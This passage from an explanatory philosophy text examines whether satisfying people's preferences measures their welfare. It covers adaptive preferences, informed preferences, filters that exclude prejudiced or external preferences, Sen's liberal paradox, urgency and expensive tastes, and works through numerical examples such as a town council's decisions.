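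Suppose a household has eight rotis to share. The husband wants six. The wife has eaten two a day since childhood and wants two. If he gets six and she gets two, both have all they want, and any other division would give one of them less. The wife is malnourished, but by the preference standard the division can't be improved.

Her modest wants may also be part of why she gets so little. Sen treats a household as a place where people both cooperate and bargain, and he suggests that someone who attaches less value to her own well-being will tend to get a worse deal. An inequality can therefore last partly because the people who lose by it have stopped objecting. Sen reports an observation that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family was doing. He denies that this shows she has no welfare of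 her own. Hunger and illness are bad for her whether or not she thinks of them that way. The harm was also large enough to appear in population figures. Sen calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's.

### The Singur survey

Sen's most striking evidence on this point comes from a 1944 survey at Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, for the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2022) describes the survey as India's first public health survey. The participants included many widows and widowers, who rated their own health.

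In Nussbaum's summary, 45.6 per cent of the widowers ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5 per cent of the widows, none of whom chose "indifferent". But widows in India tended to be especially badly off for food and health care. Sen and Nussbaum infer that the widows had grown so used to poor health that they no longer noticed it or thought it worth reporting.

The gap is enormous, but it isn't enough to support the whole argument. In her summary, Nussbaum compares what these widows said with how widows in general tended to live, so we can't tell from it how ill these particular women were. Class notes from Pomona College, which quote the summary, record a student's warning against taking such examples at face value, since the women may have had other priorities. A widow who depended on relatives for her meals might also have had good reason not to complain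 to a stranger. And the women were asked about their health, not their preferences. A woman who wrongly believes she is well, or says so when she isn't, can still prefer being healthy to being ill.

Later evidence on whether deprived people under-report illness is mixed. People in Kerala, who live longer than most Indians, report more illness than the national average, while people in poorer Bihar and Uttar Pradesh report far less. Sen would expect this, but people who live longer also have more time to develop chronic diseases, and people who see doctors more often are more likely to know what is wrong with them. *Morbidity in India since 1944* cites one published article that tested Sen's view on Indian data. In that 2009 article, S. V. Subramanian and colleagues found that people with no education reported more illness than the most educated people, the opposite of what we would expect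 if deprivation generally made people overlook their ill health.

### Nussbaum's brick carrier and Baber's reply

Nussbaum concludes from such cases that governments shouldn't take existing preferences as their standard. She thinks they should secure certain central capabilities for everyone, such as being able to live a life of normal length, whether or not people ask for them. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln. Jayamma's work was heavier than the men's, but she earned less and had no chance of promotion. She didn't protest or waste energy on getting upset, because she thought nothing would change. Nussbaum also describes women in Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They didn't seem angry about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. They then demanded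 water, electricity and a health visitor.

Baber thinks Nussbaum has misdescribed the women. On Baber's account, a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. It needn't involve any craving or frustration. The fox who called the grapes sour still preferred them to mice, because he would have jumped for them if they had come within reach. Jayamma would have taken a better job if anyone had offered her one. She saw what happened to other women like her, sensibly concluded that no one would, and spared herself the misery of wishing. Baber compares this with her own diet. She no longer yearns for bread and cheese, but she would go back to them at once if they stopped making her gain weight.

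On this view, the welfare claim explains why Jayamma is badly off. She is stuck with an option she ranks low, and a better job would give her one she ranks higher. The same goes for the women in Andhra Pradesh. Baber doubts that they would ever have said, "We don't like clean water, we enjoy our malnutrition". They learned from the programme that they might get something better.

In the roti example, the wife wants two because there are only eight and she expects her husband to take six. If there were twelve, and nobody would think her greedy, she might well choose four, in which case her preference hasn't adapted.

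Baber also finds Nussbaum's diagnosis insulting. Nussbaum wrote out what she took to be Jayamma's thoughts and suggested that Jayamma had no concept of herself as a person with rights. According to Baber, Nussbaum had never discussed rights with Jayamma or the other women, and inferred their outlook from what they put up with. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has raised a similar worry about disabled people. If observers assume that a contented disabled person must have adapted to misfortune, nothing she says about her own life can count as evidence against that assumption.

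Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), shares some of this concern. She argues that a woman who goes along with a harmful custom may be trading one basic good for another, such as her health for a secure place in her community, and that outsiders shouldn't assume she can't think for herself. But Khader doesn't defend the preference standard, because she thinks bad circumstances can deform what people want and that it would be wrong for development to aim at satisfying deformed wants, a position Baber criticises.

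Baber accepts that some preferences really do change. In 1973, employees held hostage in a Stockholm bank became attached to their captors, and one hostage begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. The hostages weren't eager to escape when they had the chance, whereas Vasanti and the women of Andhra Pradesh took better options once they believed they could have them. Baber infers that this deeper kind of adaptation is rare.

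Her test is a good one, but we can apply it only after the better option has appeared. The protests in Andhra Pradesh are also consistent with both explanations. The women may have wanted clean water all along, or they may have come to want it when they realised they could have it.

Surveys about wife-beating are similarly hard to interpret. In 19 countries, a third or more of women agreed that a husband can be justified in beating his wife. Baber suspects that many of them thought they were being asked what local custom allowed. In Nigeria the share of women who agreed fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013, and in Benin from 39 to 10 per cent over a similar period. Secondary education and household wealth best predicted disagreement, while women with paid jobs were often at least as likely to agree as women without them. Baber thinks that the women who disagreed had learned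 about other ways to live and had come to separate local rules from right and wrong. That is plausible, but if they had accepted the rule before, then some of their values have changed, and they didn't simply apply their earlier preferences to new information.

Baber shows in her reply that much of what people call adaptive preference is a reasonable response to bad options. But her notion of preference is far from anything that economists measure. The women in Andhra Pradesh had not demanded clean water or chosen it, and apparently felt no anger at being without it. A planner who looked only at their requests and purchases would have missed the preference that, according to Baber, they had all along.

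### Informed preferences

The replies about Vasanti, the surgeon and Andhra Pradesh all appeal to what people would prefer if they knew more. Harsanyi built this idea into his theory by distinguishing manifest from true preferences, as Qizilbash (2018) explains in *The market, utilitarianism and the corruption argument*. A person's manifest preferences are those her behaviour shows, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she were informed and in the best state of mind for making a rational choice. The philosopher James Griffin defended a similar view about desires, in which a desire is informed when the person forms it by appreciating the nature of what she desires.

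This handles many mistaken preferences well but does nothing about remote or committed ones. Parfit could know everything about the stranger on the train and still want her to succeed, and the soldier may understand exactly what a grenade will do. A defender therefore needs two filters, one for ignorance and one for preferences that aren't about the person's own good.

It is also unclear which information should count. If "relevant" information is whatever would change what she prefers, it includes too much. A vivid account of what is happening in the other guests' stomachs might put someone off dinner parties, but it is hard to believe that dinner parties were therefore bad for her all along. If only facts that bear on her good are relevant, we need to know what her good is before we can use the test.

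Some of the information may be impossible to combine. To choose with full knowledge between life as a nun and life as a jazz musician, a person would have to know what living each life is like. The philosopher David Sobel argued in the 1990s that no single person could take in all the lives she might lead and compare them fairly. Someone who remembers the jazz clubs may be unable to experience the convent as a lifelong nun does.

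Fumagalli's more modest standard requires only what people can actually attain. It avoids most of the unrealistic assumptions, but people who meet it can still be wrong about what is good for them, as in the case of the student who became a surgeon, who had probably met it.

A fully informed version of a person might not want what the actual person needs. A visitor who knew everything about a city wouldn't want a map, for example, but the real visitor needs one. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore proposed that we ask what the informed version of a person would want her actual, uninformed self to want. The informed visitor would tell the real one to get a map. This is an improvement, but it makes the informed self something like an adviser, who can have her own motives. She might put duty before the actual person's happiness, or find the actual person's life so limited that she would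 rather not go back to it. We could stipulate that she wants only what is good for the actual person, but that would make the definition of welfare circular.

A man who loves brass bands might prefer string quartets if he had heard all the music in the world. If we give him a season of quartets now, he will be bored, and getting what his informed self prefers will have done him no good. Ron, the man with pneumonia who wanted the wrong medicine, is different, because he already wants to get well and the right medicine serves that wish. When information corrects a person's view of how to reach his own ends, he has a reason to accept the correction, but when it would give him new ends, the appeal to his own preferences is much weaker, and so is the anti-paternalist argument that relied on them.

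Harsanyi and Griffin both listed what informed people want. Griffin's list is autonomy and liberty, accomplishment, enjoyment, deep personal relations and understanding. Harsanyi's is similar but adds good health, physical security, the enjoyment of beauty, and having children and being a good parent to them. These lists make them look much like objective list theorists, but Harsanyi's explanation is different. Qizilbash notes that Harsanyi thought human beings have much the same basic desires because they have much the same biological and psychological needs.

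The difference matters when someone's informed preferences are unusual. Suppose a woman with all the information she could want thinks carefully about having children and decides against it. On Harsanyi's view, children wouldn't be good for her, because she doesn't want them even when informed. An objective list theorist who counted parenthood as a good would have to say she was missing something. Most of us would side with Harsanyi about children, but it is less clear that we would side with him about someone who, after equally careful thought, didn't want friends or understanding.

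### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson agree with the critics that welfare isn't preference satisfaction, because people aren't always self-interested and because false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. But they argue that preferences can still be useful evidence of welfare, which is all welfare economics needs. In the same way, a thermometer can be useful even though heat isn't the height of a column of mercury.

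On their account, preferences are reliable evidence when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. Both conditions usually hold when someone buys shoes, because she will wear them herself, can try them on, and has owned shoes before. The first condition fails for the soldier and for Parfit on the train. The second fails for Ron, and for Vasanti if we go by her choice to stay. Jayamma may have been an excellent judge of her interests, but her job is evidence only that it was better for her than the alternatives she thought she had. It doesn't show that she was doing well, or that a higher wage wouldn't have helped her.

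The evidential view would change how the council reads its survey. The park got 900 points from 300 defenders, and the car park got 600 from 600 supporters. Suppose 120 of the defenders never go to the park, will feel no better or worse whatever happens to it, and want it only for other people's children. Their 360 points aren't evidence about their own welfare. Suppose also that 50 of the car park's supporters thought parking would be free, and wouldn't care either way if they knew about the charges. Without these answers, the park has 540 points and the car park has 550.

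The survey doesn't show that the council should pave the park, because it covered only adults. The children's welfare counted only through the wishes of adults who cared about them. To judge welfare, the council should count the park's benefit to the children directly, perhaps by looking at how often they use it and whether they have anywhere else to play. Preferences are then one kind of evidence, and other kinds can outweigh them.

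Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that the evidential defence is incomplete because its defenders still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable evidence of welfare. *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* raises a similar difficulty for policy-makers who would rather not commit to any theory of well-being, since they still need some way to link preferences to well-being. We can check a thermometer because we have other ways to tell hot from cold, but to check whether Ana is a good judge of her own welfare, we need some independent idea of how well she is doing.

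The choice between theories of welfare hardly matters in easy cases. Hedonists, preference theorists and objective list theorists can all agree that untreated pneumonia is bad for Ron and that clean water is good for a village. But they can disagree about a novelist who is miserable for ten years while she writes the book she always wanted to write. A hedonist would say she is doing badly, while a preference theorist might say she is doing very well. We can't say whether her choice is good evidence of her welfare without taking a side.

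Even so, the evidential view is easier to defend than the welfare claim, and it keeps the presumption in favour of what people choose for themselves. That presumption is strong for choices like shoes and lunch, and weaker for decisions that people make once, with little information and few alternatives. But preferences no longer all have the same standing, because a well-informed preference about one's own life is better evidence of welfare than a guess, and a preference that isn't about the person's own good may be no evidence of her welfare.

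It is hard to say how to treat preferences that aren't based on a person's own interests. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, argues that when preferences aren't good evidence of welfare, there is little reason to satisfy them. A driver who would gain from a car park might vote for a park instead, because he thinks a town should have somewhere for its children to play. His vote is no evidence that the park is good for him, so it should count for nothing in a calculation of welfare, even though his reason may be the best that anyone in the town has offered.

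## Should cruel, prejudiced or meddling preferences count?

Suppose a family of four wants to rent an empty house in the town with the park. The family belongs to a minority, and the town's 1,000 adults would rather not have them as neighbours. If the family moves in, each of these adults loses 1 unit of utility and each family member gains 100, on the common scale we assumed for the park.

Residents' loss: 1,000 × 1 = 1,000

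Family's gain: 4 × 100 = 400

A council that adds up preferences will keep the family out. The problem is the equal-weight claim, which counts a preference based on dislike of one's neighbours as much as an equally strong preference for having somewhere to live. The welfare claim isn't the problem, because we can suppose that the residents know the facts and really would be worse off with the family there.

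*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses a similar case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority finds it very disagreeable even to know that a small minority is present. Williams asked whether such feelings should count at all. Sen made the point with two outcomes that have identical utilities. Say a poor man starts with 4 units of utility and a rich man with 10. In one outcome, the government taxes the rich man to help the poor one. In the other, it lets the poor man torture the rich one, and the poor man enjoys it. Either way, they end up with 9 and 7. Anyone who looks only at utilities has to call these outcomes equally good.

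### Are bad preferences always outweighed?

Some utilitarians would count even cruel preferences. In an essay in Sen and Williams's collection, the philosopher R. M. Hare accepts that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering it caused, it ought to prevail, but he thinks it obvious that no actual Nazi had desires that intense. He says much the same about sadists. The victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, the sadist can often find a substitute pleasure or a cure, and indulging him has enormous side effects. Critics therefore have to invent fantastic cases, and Hare doesn't trust our intuitions about those. We learn simple moral principles for use in ordinary life, often under stress, and he sees no reason to expect them to work in situations nobody is likely to meet.

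Chang replies that such a case doesn't require anyone to have a fantastically strong desire, because the critic can instead imagine more people with a weak one. If each resident's objection is a hundredth as strong as each family member's wish to move in, a town with more than 400 such residents would still shut the family out. Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, made the same criticism of Hare. Chang adds that less extreme cases are easy to find. Counting racist or xenophobic satisfaction as a benefit could tip a government's close decision about segregation or immigration.

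Spite also occurs outside thought experiments. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* mentions economists' "money burning" games as evidence that people will sometimes make others worse off at a cost to themselves. These games don't show whether anyone's spite is strong enough to outweigh a victim's suffering, so Hare may still be right about the lone sadist. But his answer doesn't work for the town, where many weak dislikes add up.

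Hare also hoped that people would lose their harmful desires if institutions stopped encouraging them, and Kaplow and Shavell make a similar suggestion. If the residents got used to the family within a year, their total loss might be small, and the council should let the family in. This is a sensible prediction about many towns, but the argument makes the family's claim depend on whether its neighbours can get over their prejudice, so the case for keeping the family out grows stronger the more stubborn the neighbours are.

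### Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences

Harsanyi preferred to leave "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" out of the sum. He argued that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, and all his wants still count except the hostile ones.

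To apply this filter, the council has to ask the residents for their reasons, which it never did in the case of the park. Suppose it gets these answers:

- 350 residents despise the minority and want its members to do badly.
- 450 wish the family no harm, but would rather the house went to people from their own group.
- 200 are short of parking, and the family has two cars.

Harsanyi's filter removes the first 350 objections. The other 650 still outweigh the family's 400, so the council keeps the family out.

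Harsanyi allowed personal preferences to give more weight to family, friends and associates than to strangers. Group loyalty seems closer to that than to sadism, so it would be hard for him to exclude favouring one's own group as a kind of malice. Sen and Williams ask what makes a preference antisocial. It can't be that satisfying it frustrates somebody else, since that is also true of wanting to win a race. Defining antisocial preferences as those that oppose other people's preferences would include many ordinary moral attitudes, among them Harsanyi's own objection to envy. Harsanyi thought that utilitarians still lacked a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

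Sen and Williams also raise a mathematical problem. Harsanyi's utilities come from people's attitudes to gambles over whole outcomes, like Ana's 70 per cent chance of keeping the park. If a resident despises the family and also needs a parking space, his answers will reflect both, and the council can't work out from them what he would have said without the contempt. If the council tries to subtract the contempt, the remaining numbers may not form a consistent scale.

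### Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader filter in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences about what other people should have or do. His example is a state law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might favour this policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one, or for both reasons. External preferences needn't be hostile. A white man who is pleased when black people succeed, but more pleased when white people do, also has one.

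Dworkin thought the only defensible kind of utilitarianism would ignore external preferences altogether. In the town, this removes 800 objections and leaves the 200 about parking, so the family can move in.

| Rule | Residents' losses | Family's gains | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 1,000 | 400 | Keep the family out |
| Exclude malice | 650 | 400 | Keep the family out |
| Exclude external preferences | 200 | 400 | Let the family in |

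Chang reports that Harsanyi later came round to Dworkin's view and agreed that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences.

Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. Suppose a second family of four, from the residents' own group, wants the same house just as much. If we count only what the two families want, they tie at 400 each. But the 450 residents who favour their own group add 450 to the second family's total, so it wins by 850 to 400. Its wants have counted once because its members have them, and again because the residents prefer that sort of family. Dworkin thought that utilitarianism appeals to us mainly because it treats everyone's wishes equally. He argued that it stops doing so when people's chances depend on how much respect or affection others have for them.

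H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that the real danger is undercounting. Each of the 450 neighbours has contributed one unit, like everybody else, so a council that ignores them treats them as less than equal. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" begs the question, because the extra 450 look like a duplicate only if we have already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase only to summarise his argument.

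Dworkin had a better argument, based on the content of these preferences. A Nazi wants Jews, because they are Jews, to have less of what they want. Under utilitarianism, everyone's preferences have equal weight. Dworkin argues that a utilitarian official must therefore regard the Nazi's theory as false and try to defeat it, and so can't treat the Nazi's preference as one more want to satisfy.

Chang thinks this argument goes too far in calling it a contradiction to count such a preference. Someone can believe a theory is wrong and still give weight to its followers' wishes. But that person would then be like a pollster, carrying out opinions they think mistaken at the expense of people who don't share them. The argument also excludes the wrong set of preferences. It excludes the political preferences of a follower of John Rawls, whose egalitarian theory of justice isn't utilitarian either,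 but not those of the 450 neighbours, who may have no political theory and simply feel warmer towards people like themselves. Chang excludes the neighbours' preferences by appealing more directly to equality, arguing that a preference based on unequal concern for others shouldn't influence a procedure meant to be impartial.

### Benevolence and moral conviction

A filter for external preferences also removes many good ones, such as the driver's wish to keep the park for other people's children. Preferences that come from love within a family are external too. Suppose each of the four family members gains 100 units, 45 for themselves and 55 from wanting the other three to have a decent home. Filtering cuts the family's total gain from 400 to 4 × 45 = 180, which is less than the 200 units of worry about parking, so the council keeps the family out.

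Yew-Kwang Ng defends not counting people's concern for the welfare of others, because otherwise a child's happiness would count once for the child and again for everyone who loves her. This rule is a reasonable way to avoid duplication, but a mother whose child is miserable is also worse off herself, and it seems odd to exclude her unhappiness because it comes from love.

Dworkin's filter even excludes some preferences people have about their own lives. He would exclude a person's wish for less of some good if she wants less only on condition that others have more. Chang points out that a planner who followed this rule would ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling and would have a reason to make them do less of it, which Dworkin presumably didn't want. Chang also quotes the economist Michael Hanemann, who noted that no economist estimating the demand for fish before the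 Second Vatican Council proposed excluding Catholics on the grounds that they ate fish out of duty.

Chang therefore revises the filter so that moral convictions count when they affect what people want for themselves, but not when they concern how others should live. A woman who objects to pornography can ask the council to keep it off the billboards she walks past, but she has no claim to control what her neighbour reads at home.

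This is an improvement, although people can often redescribe one kind of preference as the other. A resident might say he only wants to enjoy a walk through streets where everyone looks like him. Chang notes that Dworkin needs a narrow definition of a "good" to prevent this, perhaps one restricted to sensory or physical experiences. Even that may not be enough, since the resident could say he dislikes the experience of seeing the family.

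Other people's prejudice can also give someone an ordinary personal interest. Suppose the 200 residents were worried about house prices instead of parking, and prices would fall only because buyers dislike the minority. The owners would lose money whether or not they shared the prejudice. The United States Supreme Court faced a comparable problem in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), where a mother lost custody of her child after marrying a man of another race. The Court ruled that private biases may be beyond the law's reach, but that "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect".

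Dworkin knew that a vote doesn't separate the personal from the external parts of people's preferences. He therefore wanted to give people rights, such as free expression and free choice in sexual relations, where external preferences are likely to decide the result. If the council recognises a right to rent a house regardless of one's group, it can let the family in without questioning 1,000 people about their motives.

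### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that even a little personal liberty can conflict with a unanimous preference. Most of us think a person should be free to choose the colour of her own walls and whether to sleep on her back or her belly, even if a "nosey" majority cares about her choice. Sen turned this idea into a very weak condition, minimal liberty, which requires only that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options.

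In his example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but if somebody must, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) includes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's version, in which Lewd hopes to corrupt Prude, while Prude thinks the book is less dangerous in his own hands. From best to worst, their rankings are:

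- Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.
- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it.

Now apply liberty and the Pareto principle:

1. If Prude isn't reading the book, it is up to Lewd whether he reads it himself. He wants to, so "Lewd reads it" is better than "nobody reads it".
2. If Lewd isn't reading the book, it is up to Prude whether he reads it himself. He doesn't want to, so "nobody reads it" is better than "Prude reads it".
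3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle it is better.

These three judgments form a cycle:

Lewd reads > nobody reads > Prude reads > Lewd reads

Whichever outcome we choose, another is better, so there is no best choice.

The cycle arises because each man cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. Suppose each gets 1 unit from having his way about his own reading and 2 from having his way about the other's.

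| | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude, about himself | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prude, about Lewd | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lewd, about himself | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lewd, about Prude | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total, all preferences | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Total, personal preferences only | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If we count every preference, the best result is that Prude reads the book, although Lewd wants to read it and Prude doesn't. Dworkin's filter gives the book to Lewd, but both men would rather Prude had it. The filter therefore overrides a unanimous preference, which Kaplow and Shavell's theorem implies must happen in some situation.

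Sen concluded that we shouldn't always follow the Pareto principle, because a unanimous preference may come from two people meddling in each other's affairs. The philosopher Robert Nozick went further and gave rights priority in every case. On his view, people first exercise their rights as they choose, and society can then rank only the options that remain.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to. Both would get a result they prefer, and it seems paternalistic to stop them. The political philosopher Brian Barry also thought a liberal should let people make their own choices, including choices like this one, with as few constraints as possible.

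One of Sen's answers was that Lewd can't be sure Prude will read the book once he has it. Chang replies, correctly, that this practical obstacle doesn't mean the exchange would be bad if it worked. Sen also complained that Gibbard gives up rights whenever they conflict with the Pareto principle. But each man gives up only his own right, in return for something he values more.

Sen's most interesting answer is that Prude or Lewd might refuse the deal out of respect for the other's liberty, even though it would make him happier. Whether this resolves the paradox depends on what "preference" means. If it means choice, a man who refuses the deal doesn't prefer its result, so the preference for it is no longer unanimous. If it means happiness, both men still prefer the deal, so the Pareto principle still supports it even though one of them has rejected it on moral grounds. Chang thinks the principle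 has little moral force when one of the supposed beneficiaries doesn't want the benefit. That seems right, although it means a person's moral convictions count after all, at least when he is deciding whether to give up his own rights.

Bargaining is less attractive in the town. Suppose that a unit of utility is worth £100 to everyone. If the family has a right to rent the house, each resident could pay it £60 to stay away and so avoid a loss worth £100. The family would get £60,000 for giving up something worth £40,000 to it. Everyone prefers this deal, but the residents are still paying to keep a minority out. If the residents have a right to refuse newcomers, the family would have to offer them £100,000 but would pay at most £40,000, so it would get neither the house nor any money. The family ends up elsewhere in both cases, and whether it gets paid depends on who had the right to begin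 with. The council can't use Gibbard's proposal to decide who should have that right.

### Can preferences justify a filter?

Goodin (2010) argues in *Laundering preferences* that theories based on what people want have a persistent problem with preferences too perverse to deserve our respect. If we look only at utility, we can't distinguish between what a starving person gains from being fed and what he gains from indulging his sadism. Goodin recommends filtering such preferences out. He thinks we can justify this while still deciding by people's preferences, because choosing to decide that way affects which preferences we can count.

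How Goodin's argument applies to the town depends on why the council adds up preferences. If it does so because everyone's wants deserve equal consideration, it has a good reason to ignore the 350 residents who despise the family. On Chang's reading of equality, it should also ignore the 450 who favour their own group, which lets the family in by 400 to 200. But if the council only wants to produce as much satisfaction as possible, it has no reason to exclude prejudiced residents' preferences, because their satisfaction is as good as anyone else's.

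Harsanyi's veil of ignorance doesn't filter out such preferences either. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,004 people, with that person's tastes, would expect to lose (1,000 − 400) / 1,004, or about 0.6 units, if the family moved in, so he would keep it out. To exclude these preferences, Harsanyi needed the further idea that morality rests on goodwill. Sen and Williams describe this as a simple moral consideration that no purely formal condition on preferences can capture.

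The council could ask residents which preferences they want it to count, but the 800 with external preferences might well ask it to count theirs. Some of them might stop objecting if they had more information, such as by knowing the family. But a sadist may know exactly how much his victim suffers, and Harsanyi accepted that an antisocial preference could survive full information and careful reasoning.

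Respect was already a reason for counting preferences, so a defender can say that a filter based on equal respect only makes the procedure consistent with its purpose. This defence of filtering is fair, but it abandons the equal-weight claim, because it excludes some preferences using a standard that doesn't itself come from people's preferences.

Filtering may not satisfy the standard either. Suppose each member of the family would gain only 10 units from moving in, because they would be nearly as happy in another town. After Dworkin's filter, the residents' preferences about parking outweigh the family's by 200 to 40, so the council turns the family away. It has ignored every prejudiced preference, but it still makes the family's right to live in the town depend on how much they want to.

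## Does a stronger preference, or a bigger budget, give a stronger claim?

After the council has excluded all prejudiced preferences, it must still choose between innocent ones, such as the family's wish for the house and the neighbours' wish for easier parking. Under the equal-weight claim, the stronger set of innocent preferences should win. Some philosophers disagree because they think the strength of a person's claim on others depends on what she wants and why she lacks it. When governments measure strength in money, they create another problem, because rich people can offer more than poor people for the same thing.

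### Urgency

*Preference and urgency* (Scanlon, 1975) discusses a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Suppose he asks the council for £60 a week for stone, and a neighbour who can't afford groceries asks for £60 a week for food. According to the equal-weight claim, the council should pay for the stone if the man wants it a little more than the neighbour wants to eat. Scanlon denies that the man's claim to help with the monument is as strong as a claim to help in getting enough to eat, however much the monument matters to him.

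Scanlon calls a standard subjective if it compares what happens to people solely by their own preferences, and objective otherwise. Urgency is the moral importance of an interest, judged by an objective standard that people with different tastes could accept. Nearly everyone, including people who would go hungry for the sake of something else, can see why hunger, pain or having nowhere to sleep gives a person a claim to help. But only people who share the man's faith have the same reason he does to care about his monument.

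Urgency concerns what other people owe the man, so it doesn't imply that he is wrong to want the monument or that anyone may stop him from building it. He can spend his own wages on stone, and if he spends them all and goes hungry, others may owe him a meal, because hunger is urgent for him too. A defender of the preference standard will call this wasteful, since he would rather the council spent the same £60 on stone. The best reply is that the council had a reason to spend other people's money on his hunger, and his willingness to swap the meal for stone doesn't turn that into a reason to buy stone.

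We can still consider what people want when we apply an objective standard. For example, a pork chop doesn't help a hungry man who won't eat pork. People who disagree about religion can also agree that everyone needs some time and freedom to pursue a faith or a project. The monument builder therefore has a claim to religious freedom, and perhaps to rent a plot of land on the same terms as the football club, but caring more about his monument doesn't strengthen his claim.

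By the standard of urgency, the family has the stronger claim if it has nowhere else to live, because a home matters more than a convenient parking space. In the house example, though, its members would be nearly as happy in another town, so their need for housing doesn't settle the matter. A defender of urgency would have to say that people also have an important interest in being able to live where they choose. That is plausible but needs an argument, and the residents could reply that they have an interest in getting to their own front doors. The standard also leaves open how many minor interests, if any, would outweigh a serious one.

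Scanlon himself thought the reasons for using an objective standard seemed inconclusive and possibly circular. We might say that food comes first because people with different aims could all accept a rule that puts it first. But the monument builder would accept that rule only if he already thought claims should depend on interests he shares with others, which is what we were trying to prove. Still, he would struggle to persuade anyone else to accept a rule based on intensity, because it would require people with moderate wants to give way to anyone with a consuming passion, whatever it was for.

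### Expensive tastes

Some people need a lot of money to be as satisfied as their neighbours are with a little. Suppose Louis enjoys only old claret and plovers' eggs, so he gets one unit of welfare for every £10 he receives. Milo is happy with beans and gets one unit for every £2. The council has £120 to divide between them.

| Rule | Louis | Milo |
|---|---|---|
| Equal money | £60 (6 units) | £60 (30 units) |
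| Equal welfare | £100 (10 units) | £20 (10 units) |
| Greatest total welfare | £0 (0 units) | £120 (60 units) |

Someone who wants to equalise preference satisfaction has to give Louis five times as much as Milo. Someone who wants the largest total, like the council in the park case, gives Louis nothing, and neither of them considers how he came by his tastes.

Dworkin (1981), in *What is Equality?*, used such cases to argue against equality of welfare and for equality of resources, the view that people should have equal shares of money and other means and live as well as they can on them. He imagined Louis, who deliberately acquired expensive tastes, and thought it plain that Louis shouldn't get extra money for them. He also pointed out that people don't value enjoyment equally. Two scholars may both love creative work, but one may give up more pleasure for it than the other. Making them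 equally happy may leave them unequal in something that matters more to them.

Dworkin argued that we can't define fair shares of resources by how much people reasonably regret about their lives. Anyone can regret not having another million pounds. To tell whether a person's regret is reasonable, we have to compare her life with the one she could have had on a fair share. We therefore need to know what a fair share is before we can measure how far her life falls short.

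John Rawls took a similar view in his essay in Sen and Williams's collection. He compared a person satisfied with milk, bread and beans to one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Rawls measured people's shares by primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which are useful for almost any way of life. He thought citizens help form their own preferences and can take responsibility for them. He argued that compensating people for expensive tastes would require us to regard citizens as "passive carriers of desires".

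This reply works well for Louis, but many people never chose their tastes. Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, proposed that people should have equal chances of welfare rather than equal welfare. Roughly, two people have equal opportunity if they could expect equally good lives by choosing as prudently as we can reasonably ask of them. If Louis started out with the same prospects as everyone else and then trained himself to need claret, he has already had his equal opportunity and has no claim to more. But someone who was always going to be hard to satisfy started with worse prospects, so she does have a claim. Arneson could therefore still measure welfare by preferences while rejecting Louis's request.

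G. A. Cohen agreed that responsibility matters. He imagined Paul, who loves photography, and Fred, who loves fishing. Fishing is cheap, so Fred does it whenever he likes, but Paul can't afford photography. Paul could afford to fish, but he hates it and can't help hating it. Dworkin would say the two have equal resources. Cohen thought we should subsidise Paul's photography, much as towns subsidise leisure centres, because Paul isn't responsible for his disadvantage.

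Knight (2009) notes that Dworkin made an exception for cravings. If someone wants to be free of a taste because it frustrates the rest of their life, Dworkin treated the taste like a disability, which on his view calls for compensation. This exception doesn't cover Paul, who is glad to love photography and is unhappy only about the price of film.

Cohen's most persuasive case is a man who can move his arms as well as anyone else, but whose muscles hurt badly afterwards unless he takes an expensive medicine. He lacks no ordinary ability, so it is hard to describe the medicine as making up for a lack of resources, yet most of us would want him to have it. If he, like Louis, needed £10 for each unit of welfare, their lines in the table would be identical. We can tell their claims apart only by asking what the money is for and whether they could have avoided needing it.

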